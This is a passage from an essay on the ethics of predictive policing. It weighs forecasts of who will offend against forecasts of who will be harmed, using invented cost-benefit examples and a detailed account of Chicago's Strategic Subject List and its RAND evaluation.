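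That charge needs a limit, because many accepted measures burden harmless people for the sake of others. Airport staff search every passenger, and health authorities sometimes quarantine travellers who turn out not to be infected. People tend to accept such measures when the burden is small or everyone shares it.

Any safety the programme provides benefits the public, but the costs of a stop can be large and fall on a few people. In February 2025 a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo at the Border Patrol's request. He was driving packages from immigrant communities in South Carolina towards the Mexican border. The officer found no contraband but arrested him for carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his supervisor said had come from customers. Prosecutors never charged him. His employer, a small trucking company, told Tau and Burke that it had spent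 about $20,000 on legal fees to clear his name and recover the trailer.

The dilemma also leaves out a third possibility, that police believe a person may or may not offend and try to influence the choice. An officer who tells a man that he seems to be heading for prison, and gives him the number of a job programme, is treating him as someone who can decide. Because of the victim–offender overlap, the visit may also protect the man himself. Susser's argument is therefore much stronger against secret stops, or the repeated night visits in Pasco County, than against an honest warning with an offer of help. Susser also thinks part of the wrong is that police hold the forecast, and would rather give it to social workers.

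### Being held to one's past

A warning assumes that the person can still change course, but a forecast may give them no credit for doing so:

1. People should be able to end the state's suspicion of them by behaving well.
2. Offending forecasts depend on old arrests, past associations and other facts that nobody can now change.
3. A flagged person therefore cannot end the suspicion.

Susser compares such forecasts to Medusa, because they freeze people in their pasts. Someone may still be on the list after years of doing nothing suspicious. The Pasco County sheriff's manual described its "prolific offenders" as "not likely to reform", according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. The same paper describes the Gangs Matrix, a database that London's Metropolitan Police began using in 2011 to track people it linked to gangs. Before 2019, roughly 38 per cent of the people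 on it had a risk score of zero, meaning that the police and their partners saw no chance that they would be involved in violence. People on the Matrix were more than twice as likely as others to be stopped and searched, although this does not prove that being listed was the cause.

The natural reply is that analysts can make old arrests count less, or not at all. Some of the Chicago model's features counted only recent arrests, so an old arrest eventually dropped out of them. A points system could halve a person's score for every year without an arrest, which would take someone from 16 points to one in four years. Using a person's past is not unique to algorithms either, since judges consider previous convictions when they pass sentence.

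This answers the claim that nothing can remove the suspicion. But in practice, the flagged person has to stay out of police records for years while the police pay them special attention. If the score uses network data, a friend's arrest can raise it again.

People also need to know what to avoid. Schott could have escaped the Border Patrol's attention by not spending a night in Carrizo Springs, but he had no way to know that, and he had every right to go there. When the Associated Press asked for records in Texas, CBP argued that releasing them would help people "avoid detection". The agency has a point, because smugglers would study the criteria too, but innocent drivers cannot avoid matching criteria that are kept secret. This conflict is much milder when a rule covers only crimes. Police could publish a rule that flags people for gun convictions, because people would avoid being flagged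 by not committing gun crimes.

### Feedback loops

Extra police attention can also produce the evidence that seems to justify it. Suppose two cousins each carry a little cannabis one day in ten. One has an old arrest, so a model flags him, and officers search him 30 times over the next year. They find cannabis three times and arrest him each time. Nobody searches the other cousin. When the analysts retrain the model, the records show four arrests for one cousin and none for the other, and the original forecast looks correct.

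Danielle Ensign and colleagues call this a runaway feedback loop. Kristian Lum and William Isaac described it for place-based forecasts, where the model grows steadily more confident that crime is highest in the areas it had already picked out. As an objection to forecasts about people, the argument is:

1. It is unfair to police some people more heavily than others who offend just as much.
2. Police find more crime among the people they watch more closely.
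3. A model trained on what police find will direct them back to the same people.
4. So the model will preserve or increase the unfairness, whatever the analysts intend.

A common reply is to train the model on data other than arrests, which is partly why Los Angeles police chose PredPol. But victims' reports have the gaps described above, and emergency calls can also be skewed. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* cites research on a New Delhi forecasting system that uses such calls. Richer residents may call more often, and better-educated callers may give the kind of detail the system can use.

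The reply is weakest for forecasts about offenders. A victim can report a burglary without knowing who did it, and a hospital can report a gunshot wound, but the police usually have to identify a person before arrest, charge or conviction data can name them as an offender. The mechanism is therefore a serious problem for offending forecasts in theory. Its harm in practice is less certain, since the same paper finds remarkably little evidence either that data-driven policing discriminates or that it prevents crime.

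### Unequal burdens

A model free of feedback could still distribute its mistakes unequally. In the invented example below, the model has the same precision (10 per cent) and recall (50 per cent) in two neighbourhoods whose true rates of offending differ.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Residents who will offend | 20 | 10 |
| Residents flagged | 100 | 50 |
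| Flagged residents who will offend | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless residents flagged | 90 of 980 (9.2%) | 45 of 990 (4.5%) |

A harmless person in Northside is twice as likely to get a police visit as a harmless person in Southside. If most people in Northside are Black and most people in Southside are white, innocent Black residents bear a much larger share of the burden of keeping everyone safe. Critics of racial profiling argue that this is unjust even when the police's statistics are accurate.

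Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser reply that an unequal burden is not unfair if the group that bears it gains more than it loses. David Boonin adds that Black Americans are disproportionately victims of crime and so gain the most when crime falls. But the gains and the burdens may fall on different members of the group. An older woman in Northside may be safer because police keep stopping her harmless grandson, but her safety does not compensate him for the stops.

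People can also refuse a benefit. Jonathan Parry imagines an attacker sawing through the cable of a lift with a pacifist inside. A passer-by could save the pacifist by shooting the attacker, but the pacifist forbids it. Parry argues that the passer-by may not cite the pacifist's safety as a reason to shoot. By the same reasoning, police could not defend their forecasts by citing benefits to residents who had good reason to decline those benefits.

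It is unclear how many would decline. In a 2020 Gallup poll, 19 per cent of Black Americans wanted police to spend less time in their area, and 81 per cent wanted the same amount or more. But the question was about police presence in general, and someone who welcomes patrols may still object to police putting her grandson on a list.

### What prediction does to punishment

Bernard Harcourt's objection is about institutions more than individuals. In *Against Prediction* (2007), he argued that people have come to treat the link between predicting crime and punishing justly as obvious, although they chose it over other ideas of punishment. These include rehabilitation and retribution, which holds that the punishment should fit what the offender has already done. Susser explains that as police and courts come to think of their work as managing risk, a person's predicted riskiness becomes the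 reason for using force against them.

Suppose two men commit identical burglaries. One is 19 and unemployed, and several of his friends have been in prison. The other is 45 and has a steady job. A judge who cares only about what they deserve would give them the same sentence, but a judge who cares about risk may keep the younger one in prison longer because of his age and his friends.

Harcourt's critics can answer that a visit or a stop is not a punishment, and that a city can use forecasts in policing without letting judges use them in sentencing. Even if people did choose to make prevention a central purpose of criminal justice, that may have been a good choice, since preventing harm is a large part of why anyone wants police. But prevention can easily become punishment. In Pasco County, the pressure that deputies put on flagged people amounted to punishment without a new crime, a trial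 or a fixed end.

### The case for acting on offending forecasts

A small number of people commit most serious crime. Critics of offending forecasts therefore face the objection, which Susser acknowledges, that police with a forecasting tool would be negligent not to use it when they face a serious threat.

Police would still make predictions without the tool. One former official told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol programme was a more sophisticated version of what agents had always done when they developed hunches about smugglers' routes and then found a legal reason to stop the car. Ordinary police judgement is often wrong too. According to the Institute for Justice (2023), the law firm that represents Schott, Texas officers conducted searches at 379,680 stops in 2022 and found contraband in substantially less than half of them.

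One advantage of a model is that researchers can count its errors and compare them with those of officers, as they did in Philadelphia. The Border Patrol has largely prevented such a comparison by hiding what prompted its stops. One former agent claimed that the programme found contraband 85 per cent of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious, but that figure may reflect his skill more than the algorithm. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. After finding nothing in Schott's car, the deputy remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Without a public record of the stops, outsiders cannot tell which account is most accurate.

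The strongest argument for forecasting who will offend is that future victims have claims too. Suppose the police flag 200 people in the invented town as likely shooters, and 20 of them would each shoot one person if the police did nothing. The police visit all 200, which prevents a quarter of those shootings. Five people avoid being shot, and 180 people who would never have shot anyone get an unnecessary visit, or 36 for each shooting prevented.

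If a visit is a polite conversation and an offer of work, it would be hard to tell a wounded person that the police stayed away out of respect for those 36 people. But the 36 have a serious complaint if deputies hammer on their doors at midnight. The calculation also assumes that visits prevent a quarter of the shootings. If they prevent none, future victims gain nothing, and their claims cannot justify even a polite visit.

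## Does forecasting who may be harmed avoid those wrongs?

Suppose the 200 people on the police's list are likely to be shot rather than to shoot someone. Most of the objections to forecasting who will offend then look weaker. An officer who warns a man that he is in danger does not accuse him or presume him guilty. The visit is for the man's own benefit, so Susser's charge that police use flagged people for the sake of others doesn't seem to apply. If the forecast is wrong, the man loses only the ten minutes it takes to turn down help he did not need.

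People already accept forecasts like this in medicine. Heller and colleagues compare their Chicago model to algorithms that screen people for the risk of depression, opioid abuse or suicide. They argue that a social programme that takes on someone whose real risk is low wastes a place but is unlikely to harm that person, whereas misdirected policing may do unacceptable harm. Yen and Hung (2021), in *Achieving Equity with Predictive Policing Algorithms*, add that the people police hope to protect, such as victims of trafficking or domestic violence, are often from vulnerable groups too. A ban on forecasting could therefore also harm vulnerable people.

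This argument that predicting victims is morally different from predicting offenders makes one claim about the forecast, that it implies no fault, and two about how police use it. The comparison with medicine is weaker for the two claims about police use, because patients have usually asked to see the doctor, and the doctor cannot arrest them.

### When is it worth intervening?

A simple rule can test the argument. Let p be a flagged person's risk, H the size of the harm, s the share of that harm the intervention would prevent, and B the burden on each person flagged. Intervene if

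p × H × s > B.

Heller and colleagues make a similar calculation in money. They put the social cost of a gunshot injury at $2.3 million, based on a survey of American adults. The 500 people at the top of their list had about a 17 per cent risk of such an injury, so a programme that halved the risk would save $190,900 per person and pay for itself if it cost less than that. For the top 4,200, whose average risk was lower, the figure is $133,071. These sums are what a funder could justify spending, and they leave out anything the recipients might dislike about the programme.

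We can include that with an invented scale on which a gunshot wound counts as 1,000 points of harm and a polite but unwanted conversation counts as 1. The town could send someone to offer each of the 200 people a job, or send police officers to check on each of them ten times over the year. Each police visit counts as 5 points, for the fright, the lost sleep and the neighbours' gossip. We assume either plan would prevent a fifth of the injuries.

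| | Job offer | Ten police visits |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Injuries expected without the plan | 20 | 20 |
| Injuries prevented | 4 | 4 |
| Harm prevented | 4,000 points | 4,000 points |
| Burden per flagged person | 1 point | 50 points |
| Total burden | 200 points | 10,000 points |
| Balance | +3,800 points | −6,000 points |
| Precision needed to break even | 0.5% | 25% |

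The forecast is the same in both columns, with a precision of 10 per cent, but the job offer does a lot of good and the visits do more harm than good. As calculated earlier, even perfect recall would raise this model's precision only to 22 per cent, which is still too low for the visits to do more good than harm. The job offer does as much good as harm even at the base rate for the whole town. If jobs cost nothing, the town could offer one to everybody and would not need a forecast.

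The result depends on the invented burdens. If a visit from an officer were no worse than the job conversation, ten visits would impose a burden of 10 points against a benefit of 20, and the plan would pass. But ten visits might also be more than ten times as bad as one. The Appeal's *LAPD retreats from predictive policing for now* summarises an argument by the philosopher Renée Bolinger that some wrongs come from repeatedly exposing people to risks of harm, rather than from one severe mistake.

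It also matters who bears the burden. Either plan cuts each flagged person's risk from 10 to 8 per cent, a benefit worth 20 points to that person. The job offer places a burden of only 1 point on each of the 200 people flagged. Even the 180 who would have stayed safe anyway had a reason to welcome it, because nobody could tell beforehand who they were. The visits place a burden of 50 points on each person for the same 20-point benefit.

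Now suppose that every shooting prevented also prevents two acts of revenge against other people. The benefit per flagged person rises to 60 points, so the visits satisfy the rule, but 40 of those points go to others and the flagged person is still worse off. Police who make these visits are using likely victims for other people's benefit, which is what Susser objected to in the case of likely offenders.

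If the police use force, the asymmetry may reverse. In *Protect, Serve, Predict?*, the same philosopher, now publishing as Jorgensen (2025), describes a view on which police, like someone defending another person from an attack, may impose proportionate harm on others when it is necessary to stop an unjust threat. A likely offender is at least a possible source of such a threat, but being a likely victim does not make someone one. On this view, it is harder to justify stopping and searching someone because they may be shot than because they may shoot someone else.

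### Stigma and blame

People may mistake a victimisation forecast for an accusation. If a model relies mainly on arrests, anyone who learns that a man is on its list can guess that police have arrested him before. According to Yen and Hung, Chicago's police explained their model so poorly that people wrongly thought it predicted who would commit crimes, and those it flagged suffered needless stigma.

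*A Rule-Based Model for Victim Prediction* (2020) describes VIPAR, the vulnerability score that found later suspects as well as victims. It too acknowledges a concern that ranking people by vulnerability might violate the presumption of innocence. That concern would make little sense if nobody treated the score as a reason for suspicion. The paper proposes basing such models on established criminology and making them available on request. This could help someone who wants to challenge a score, but it would do little about the suspicions of neighbours who see a police car outside the house.

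Forecasting people's exposure to crime also risks blaming victims, because exposure often comes from things people choose to do. An officer could truthfully tell a bartender who walks home at two in the morning that the walk puts her at risk. But if she quits on the officer's advice, she loses her wages to prevent somebody else's crime. If she keeps the job and someone robs her, people may say she had been warned. The forecast shows only that her walk makes a robbery more likely, which does not make the robbery her fault.

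### Surveillance without consent

Finding the few people worth warning requires scoring many others. Fewer than 1% of the people the Chicago model scored were later shot. People do not agree to be scored when they report a robbery or when police arrest them.

The decision rule leaves out this loss of privacy because it counts burdens only on the people flagged. Suppose all 10,000 residents of the town would give up half a point each to keep their records out of the model. That adds up to 5,000 points, more than the entire gain from the job offer. The loss could be greater still for a forecast of vulnerability in the strict sense, because predicting how badly an assault would hurt someone calls for data on illness, disability and who else lives in the home. A forecast made to protect a person may therefore need more intimate data than a forecast of offending.

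Secrecy could also make the forecasts less useful. ISI's *Technological Disruption and the Backfire Objection to Predictive Policing*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, argues that predictive policing can erode public trust and so undermine cooperation with the police, even if it is accurate and unbiased. For example, a woman who learns that reporting an assault will raise her score might not report the next one. The police would then lose a witness and the data the model needs to identify people like her.

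### Protecting people who do not want protection

Paternalism means overriding an adult's choice for that adult's own good. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012) show in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* how easily labelling people as vulnerable can lead to paternalism. The Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics, named whole groups as vulnerable, including racial minorities and the very sick. Such labels can lead researchers to exclude people such as pregnant women or the elderly from medical trials. Doctors then know less about how to treat them, so the protection leaves them worse off.

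Rogers and colleagues conclude that protection should promote people's autonomy wherever possible. They understand autonomy as a capacity that people develop and use with the support of others, so offering help need not conflict with it. For example, a man who is afraid to stay in his neighbourhood but cannot afford to leave has more choice if the city offers him a flat elsewhere and less if officers tell him to stay indoors after dark, even if both measures would make him equally safe.

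He may also turn the flat down. Parry's reasoning about the pacifist in the lift implies that once the man has refused protection, the police may no longer cite his safety as a reason to keep visiting him. They would need another reason, such as danger to his children. This argument assumes that he understands the risk and is free to answer, which may not be true of a child or of someone whose attacker is listening.

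Respect for his choice seems to require at least telling him about the forecast, but telling him can be dangerous. Heller and colleagues warn that careless offers of help could stigmatise people or put them in further danger. Susser writes that a police visit can be embarrassing and demeaning, and can send a dangerous signal to others. Neighbours who see officers leave a man's house on friendly terms may decide that he is an informant, as Robert McDaniel said happened to him in Chicago. A man frightened by the forecast might also buy a gun, which could endanger himself and others.

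If a visit raised a man's risk from 10 to 12 per cent, the share of harm prevented would be minus 20 per cent, so the visit would fail the rule even if the officers were polite. A quiet visit from someone he trusts would be safer than one from officers in a marked car, though that person would still learn of the forecast.

### People with low scores

If the invented town helps only the people on its list, the 30 future victims whom the model missed get nothing.

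A low score can also count against someone who asks for help. A clerk who might otherwise have believed a man who said he was in danger may send him home after seeing his low score. Some victims of domestic abuse whom police had scored as low risk were later killed. A city could reduce this danger by using scores only to find more people to help, never to refuse anyone. But if it has only 200 places in its program, each one given to a person who asked is unavailable to someone on the list.

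### Why a forecast of harm leads to early action

A warning that someone may be shot is useful only before the shooting, so every victimisation forecast encourages preemptive intervention. Being preemptive does not make an intervention wrong. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025), which compares a predictive policing algorithm with one that processes video of crimes, argues that a blanket distinction between predicting and detecting crimes is too crude to settle what is morally at stake. The problem with acting early on a victimisation forecast is that police feel pressure to do something before they know what would help.

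Much of the pressure to act comes from the list itself. Suppose a police commander has the names of 20 people, each with a 10 per cent risk of being shot this year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one will be shot is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 per cent. (Shootings cluster among people who know each other, so the true figure would probably be somewhat lower.) The commander can therefore expect to have to explain before long why the police knew that a victim was in danger and did nothing, whereas nobody will hold an inquiry into needless visits to the others.

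Police can face legal pressure too. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state can be responsible if the police knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life and failed to take reasonable steps. A person-based forecast, unlike a forecast about a street corner, identifies someone. A 10 per cent risk spread over a year may not count as immediate, but a cautious commander might act anyway to avoid the legal risk. American courts have generally found that police have no duty to protect a particular individual, so fear of public blame probably matters more in the United States.

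Police also have a reason of their own to see a likely victim as a problem. Asaro (2019), a philosopher of technology, contrasts two approaches to predictive policing, "Models of Threat" and an "Ethics of Care". Under the first, an agency sorts people into threats and non-threats and takes for granted what it will do about the threats. Departments judge themselves partly by the number of violent crimes, so even a likely victim is a threat to their figures. Under an ethics of care, officials start from their duties to each person in the data and consider how they could help before deciding what to predict.

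Asaro's example of an ethics of care is One Summer Plus, a Chicago programme that gave more than 700 young people minimum-wage summer jobs in 2012. The organisers took applications from 13 schools in poor neighbourhoods with high levels of violence, and did not use a sophisticated model to rank the students. Participants had 51 per cent fewer arrests for violence than a control group, though later research put the figure at 43 per cent. These figures measure arrests rather than injuries, but they suggest that a city can sometimes do a lot of good without scoring individuals. An ethics of care still carries a danger of paternalism, because people can be overbearing out of concern.

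A police force that has risk scores may come to organise its work around individuals. Marciniak (2022), in *Algorithmic policing*, drew on seven in-depth interviews with officers in a British force that had adopted automated risk scores because budget cuts forced it to prioritise. The scores helped entrench a strategy that focused on individuals and aimed to prevent repeat offending. A force that scored potential victims might also focus on individuals, even where the danger came from a badly lit street or a long-running feud.

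A forecast of who will be shot does not usually identify who will do the shooting. Yen and Hung argue that a programme is unlikely to succeed without information about what flagged people need. Police who lack this information tend to use methods they already know, and their action can fall in three places.

Forecasting who may be harmed can still wrong people, including the person at risk. Officers may visit him, follow him, or arrest him on an old warrant and justify the arrest by saying he is safer in a cell. *A Rule-Based Model for Victim Prediction* warns police not to use VIPAR solely to target the highest-ranked people aggressively, but it suggests using the score in focused deterrence, which would mean warning a likely victim not to commit violence.

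Forecasting that a man may be shot can also burden his associates. To protect him, the police have to ask who might attack him, so a victimisation forecast about one man becomes a set of improvised offending forecasts about others. Suppose he has a 10 per cent risk of being shot, and any attacker would be one of ten equally likely rivals. Each rival then has only a 1 per cent chance of shooting him. If questioning each rival once imposes a burden of 5 points, questioning all ten imposes 50. Preventing a fifth of the risk to the man is worth only 20 points, so the burden outweighs the benefit unless the questioning also prevents other shootings. At least nine of the ten rivals will have done nothing to him.

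The police may also act on the whole neighbourhood, by sending more patrols or making more stops. Rogers and colleagues describe a case, involving no algorithm, in which a government imposed protective measures on entire communities. In 2007 an official inquiry reported on the sexual abuse of children in remote Aboriginal communities in Australia's Northern Territory, and stressed the importance of involving local people in any response. The federal government instead declared an emergency. It sent in more police, restricted how Aboriginal families could spend their welfare payments, and suspended parts of the Racial Discrimination Act.

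Some communities welcomed parts of the programme, and many gained resources. But their members also became more exposed than other Australians to legal penalties and official intrusion into their homes. Rogers and colleagues call this *pathogenic vulnerability*, which includes vulnerability that a policy creates or worsens while trying to reduce it. In many cases they saw little evidence that the programme's effect on child abuse justified these burdens. A review board found that anger at the programme had also made it less effective.

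Police could respond more gently to the places that forecasts identify. After a field trial of place-based forecasts in Pittsburgh, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) recommended beneficial rather than aggressive interventions, so that patrols would not harm already vulnerable communities.

### The duty to use a good forecast

These dangers are reasons to be careful with victimisation forecasts, but refusing to use them can also wrong people. If a doctor knows from a test that a patient is seriously ill and doesn't tell them, the patient has a complaint even though the doctor did not cause the illness. Someone seems to have a similar complaint if the police knew they were in danger and nobody told them.

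Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) offers a basis for this duty. As Rogers and colleagues explain, Goodin holds that people must protect those especially vulnerable to their actions and choices. The more one person can affect another's interests, the greater that person's responsibility, whether or not either chose the relationship. By this reasoning, the police have a greater responsibility towards a man once they know he is in danger and can make him safer. *Policing the Gaps* (2023) likewise argues that police can be morally culpable for failing to act, and that human rights law should recognise this explicitly.

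Goodin thinks it makes no difference how the person became vulnerable. Eva Kittay disagrees, and Rogers and colleagues agree with her, because that history can affect which response is appropriate. If a man is in danger partly because the police have failed to solve the last five shootings on his street, the police may owe him better detective work more than a visit.

Heller and colleagues defend forecasting on practical grounds. Cities already decide who gets help avoiding violence, often relying on the judgement of outreach workers and hospital staff. These people know things that are not in police records, but they can be biased too, and they cannot refer someone they have never met. Their organisations also have an incentive to choose clients who are easy to find and cheap to serve. If the people in most danger are the hardest to reach, a city that ignores the forecast may leave them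 without help.

The strength of the duty to use a forecast depends on whether anyone has a remedy that works. Heller and colleagues describe the evidence on social programmes against gun violence as limited, and the results for Cure Violence, the best-studied of them, as mixed. If nothing the city can offer would reduce the risk, the duty gives it no reason to visit the people forecast to be at risk.

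However, forecasts can help researchers find a remedy, because an experiment needs fewer people when their risk is higher. To detect that a programme halves the risk of being shot, an experiment needs 1,092 people if their average risk is 7.9 per cent, but only 680 if it is 12.3 per cent. A city that doubts its programmes could therefore have a duty to test them on high-risk people who agree to take part before offering them more widely.

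Even a strong duty to use the forecast would not justify forcing help on anyone for their own sake. The police owe this protection to the person in danger, and an adult who understands the risk can waive it.

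## What happened when Chicago scored people as "party to violence"?

The case for forecasting victims assumes that police will treat a likely victim differently from a likely offender. Between 2012 and 2019, police in Chicago scored hundreds of thousands of people without distinguishing between the two. A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six models for them. The first five were versions of the Strategic Subject List, which many people called the "heat list". The sixth, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, replaced the list in January 2019. According to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the department received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work.

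### One score for two outcomes

The first version forecast only who would be killed. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), who evaluated the pilot for RAND in *Predictions put into practice*, explain that it had two predictors. One was the number of people with whom a person had once been arrested and who later died by homicide. The other counted links one step further out, where the person had been arrested with somebody who had in turn been arrested with a later victim. The model used links from the past five years, gave recent ones more weight, and fitted a curve of roughly this form, where n is the weighted number of links:

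relative risk = a + b × n + c × n²

Because of the squared term, each additional link added more risk than the one before. For people with many links, the curve rose to thousands of times the average resident's risk. Saunders and colleagues suspected that these figures came mostly from the shape of the curve, and the model's builders capped the multiplier at 500.

Even the capped figures were probably too high. The 426 people police listed in March 2013 had an average multiplier of about 269. Chicago had 405 homicides in the following year among 2.7 million residents, a rate of 0.015 per cent. At that rate, a multiplier of 269 implies that about 17 people on the list would be killed, but only three were.

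Later versions had a broader target variable. A police order in force from January 2016 to February 2019, which the ACLU of Illinois (2025) has posted as a court exhibit, defined a "party to violence" as someone involved in a shooting or murder on either side. The models estimated the chance of this happening within 18 months. For shootings, that chance is

P(party to violence) = P(is shot) + P(shoots someone) − P(both).

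Suppose one man has an 18 per cent chance of being shot and a 2 per cent chance of shooting someone, and another man has the reverse. If neither would be both victim and shooter, each has a 20 per cent chance of being party to violence. An officer who sees only that total cannot tell which man needs protection and which is a danger to others.

Police identify so few shooters that Chicago's merged score probably forecast victims more than shooters. Heller and colleagues later trained their own model on victims alone for the same reason. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) reported that the research was supposed to focus on victims, because estimating who would shoot came uncomfortably close to the film *Minority Report*.

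Version 5 used a person's age at the latest arrest, arrests for violence, drugs and weapons, gang affiliation, the recent trend in criminal activity, and the number of times the person had been shot or seriously assaulted. Version 6 dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation. The department kept the formula secret, so the New York Times estimated it from a copy of the data without names. The score ran from 0 to 500, and each decade of age lowered it by about 40 points. Having been shot or assaulted raised it far more than arrests for drugs, weapons or domestic violence did. A man with a score of 460 who was shot in April 2016 would probably have scored about 480 by July, the same increase as being five years younger.

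Raising a man's score because he had been shot is reasonable in a forecast of who will be shot. But the "party to violence" label covered both victims and offenders, so the wound also made him look more like a possible shooter.

The department said that by version 5 a person's own history mattered much more than the deaths of associates, but associates may still have affected scores. View From the Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook* reports that the newspaper South Side Weekly found a second step that adjusted scores using the records of people arrested together. This was how a young man from the North Lawndale neighbourhood, with no arrests for violence or gun possession, became one of 153 people with the maximum score.

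### Who got a score

Everyone Chicago police had arrested in the four years before the calculation got a score, whatever the arrest was for, even a driving offence. The Office of Inspector General counted 399,412 people with a Strategic Subject List score in July 2018, and 313,513 with a risk tier from the successor model in March 2019. Someone who had been shot but never arrested got neither a score nor a tier. The department explained that it gives a permanent number to everyone it arrests and fingerprints but not to victims, so the models could not reliably track victims through its records. About a fifth of the people killed in Chicago in the year after the list began had no criminal record.

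In *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, Posadas (2017) found 133,474 people with no arrests in the released data, which contradicts the Inspector General's account. The released variables may have covered only some kinds of arrest, so someone arrested for theft could appear to have no arrests.

A police spokesman said people came to the department's attention only if they scored 250 or more. Posadas found that 287,404 people, or 72 per cent of those in the data, scored above 250.

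The size of the list makes the department's preferred statistics hard to interpret. In May 2016 Superintendent Eddie Johnson said that about 1,300 people on it were driving much of the violence. *More on CPD's "strategic subject list"* (Miller, 2016) reports that he also said about 78 per cent of the homicide victims from one weekend had been on the list. But 79 per cent of the people killed during the pilot year had a criminal history, so a list of everyone with an arrest record might have included about as large a share of victims without predicting anything. The New York Times found that the 1,400 people with the highest scores accounted for less than 20 per cent of the city's gun violence in 2016.

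The ranking had predictive value. Miles Wernick, who led the research, said that about a third of the top 400 people would be involved in a shooting within 18 months, and the released data seemed to support this. That is high precision for such a rare event.

### From a home visit to a prosecution list

The police first used the list for home visits, which they called custom notifications. The visits began in July 2013 in Austin, on the city's West Side, where the district commander, Barbara West, went to see about two dozen people over two weeks. Gorner described the visits that August in *Chicago police use 'heat list' to prevent violence*. West warned people that the police would respond with the full force of the law even to petty offences. Christopher Mallette, of the John Jay College of Criminal Justice, then offered job training, drug counselling or help with housing. A few people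 thanked them. Others on the list had moved away or were already in prison.

By 2016 the police had reportedly made more than 1,400 visits. Mallette said that about one person in five accepted help and fewer than one in ten had been shot after a visit, according to *Chicago PD tests algorithm to predict who will be shot next* in Becker's Hospital Review. The shooting figure is not evidence that the visits worked, because it has no comparison group.

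The police order made no separate provision for people who were only likely victims. It described the visits as a way of identifying "potential criminal actors and victims", and then had officers warn whomever they had identified about the consequences of crime. A visit could also have legal effects. The Office of Inspector General found that under the department's rules, people who had received one might face harsher charging decisions if police arrested them again. This applied even to people whom no court had ever convicted.

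Suppose police visit a man because two of his friends have been shot and he may be next. If they arrest him a month later with a little cocaine, he may face a heavier charge than a stranger arrested beside him with the same amount, as a result of a forecast that somebody might shoot him.

District commanders could also use the list to choose people for the Targeted Repeat-Offender Apprehension and Prosecution Program, in which police and prosecutors worked together to convict and imprison repeat offenders. The order's ten criteria included being on the Strategic Subject List and being the "Victim of a Shooting". Being shot met the second criterion and also raised a person's score on the list.

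By the end, several agencies had the scores:

| Who had the score | What they did with it |
|---|---|
| Police and their partners | Chose people for home visits |
| District commanders | Could use it to select people for tougher prosecution |
| Arresting officers | Wrote it into arrest reports from March 2015 |
| County prosecutors | Sometimes received it in defendants' records |
| County sheriff | Used it in a voluntary anti-violence programme for people in custody, and in operations in the city |
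| Mayor's office | Received briefings that sometimes mentioned whether a victim or offender had a score |

Senior police staff incorrectly told the Office of Inspector General that no outside agency had access. In 2018 a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told state senators that immigration officials also considered the list when deciding applications for legal status, according to The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021).

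The merged label made it easier for the score to spread. A social worker could treat a "party to violence" as someone in need of help, while a prosecutor could treat the same person as a suspect. Every sworn officer could look up scores, and the department did not monitor how officers used them. Many officers also misunderstood the list. About 16 per cent of the people with a score were confirmed gang members, but one commander put the share at 95 per cent, and a district intelligence officer thought all of them were.

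The scores were often out of date because nobody updated them between August 2016 and January 2019. A man who stayed out of trouble during that time kept his old score, and the score of a man shot in 2017 might not have reflected the shooting. The Office of Inspector General also found a few records of crimes dated after the person's death.

### Did the list prevent shootings?

The police would not choose people for the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues had to find unlisted people who closely resembled those on the list. Such people existed because the list did not strictly follow the scores. The police had planned to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each district plus everyone with the maximum score, but a central unit then used its own intelligence to change the selection.

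The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one arrest link to a homicide victim. For each, they estimated the probability p of being listed, called a propensity score, from age, arrests, police contacts, links and other facts. They then weighted each unlisted person by p/(1 − p), so someone with an 80 per cent probability of being listed counted as four people, and someone with a 10 per cent probability as one ninth of a person. The weighted group was equivalent to about 273 people and looked much like the 426 on the list. The listed people still had somewhat higher risk scores and more second-degree links, so they adjusted for those differences separately.

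These were the results after a year. The ranges are calculated from the standard errors in the evaluation.

| Outcome | Likelihood for listed people, relative to similar unlisted people | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Shot | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Killed | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.71 |

The evaluation found no sign that the list protected anyone, but it was too small to rule out a large effect. Listing someone might have cut their risk of being shot by more than half, or raised it by three quarters. Citywide homicides fell by about four a month after the list began, but the list was probably not the cause, because the researchers found a similar or larger drop when they pretended it had begun in any of the previous six months.

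The police had done little that could have protected people. Fewer than 5 per cent of those listed were in the one district that offered the visits. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, and in more than two thirds nobody mentioned the list. Most commanders just told their officers to contact the people on it, and officers were about 50 per cent more likely to record a contact with a listed person than with a similar unlisted person. One piece of advice from senior officers was to stop arresting listed people for minor offences and find ways to detain them for longer. The evaluation is therefore weak evidence about whether a properly delivered offer of help can prevent a shooting.

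The pilot model forecast only homicide victims, yet the police treated the people it flagged as "persons of interest", a term they normally use for possible suspects. The police had therefore blurred the distinction between likely victims and suspects before the target variable merged victims with offenders, so the merged variable cannot fully explain how Chicago treated likely victims.

Chicago police told Saunders and colleagues that after a shooting, officers looked at the people on the list as possible suspects, which may explain the rise in arrests for shootings. If so, a forecast that someone might be killed became a reason to suspect him of shooting somebody else. The list could then have raised the number of arrests without changing the number of shootings. The researchers favour this account and suggest that the list may have helped police catch more of the people responsible.

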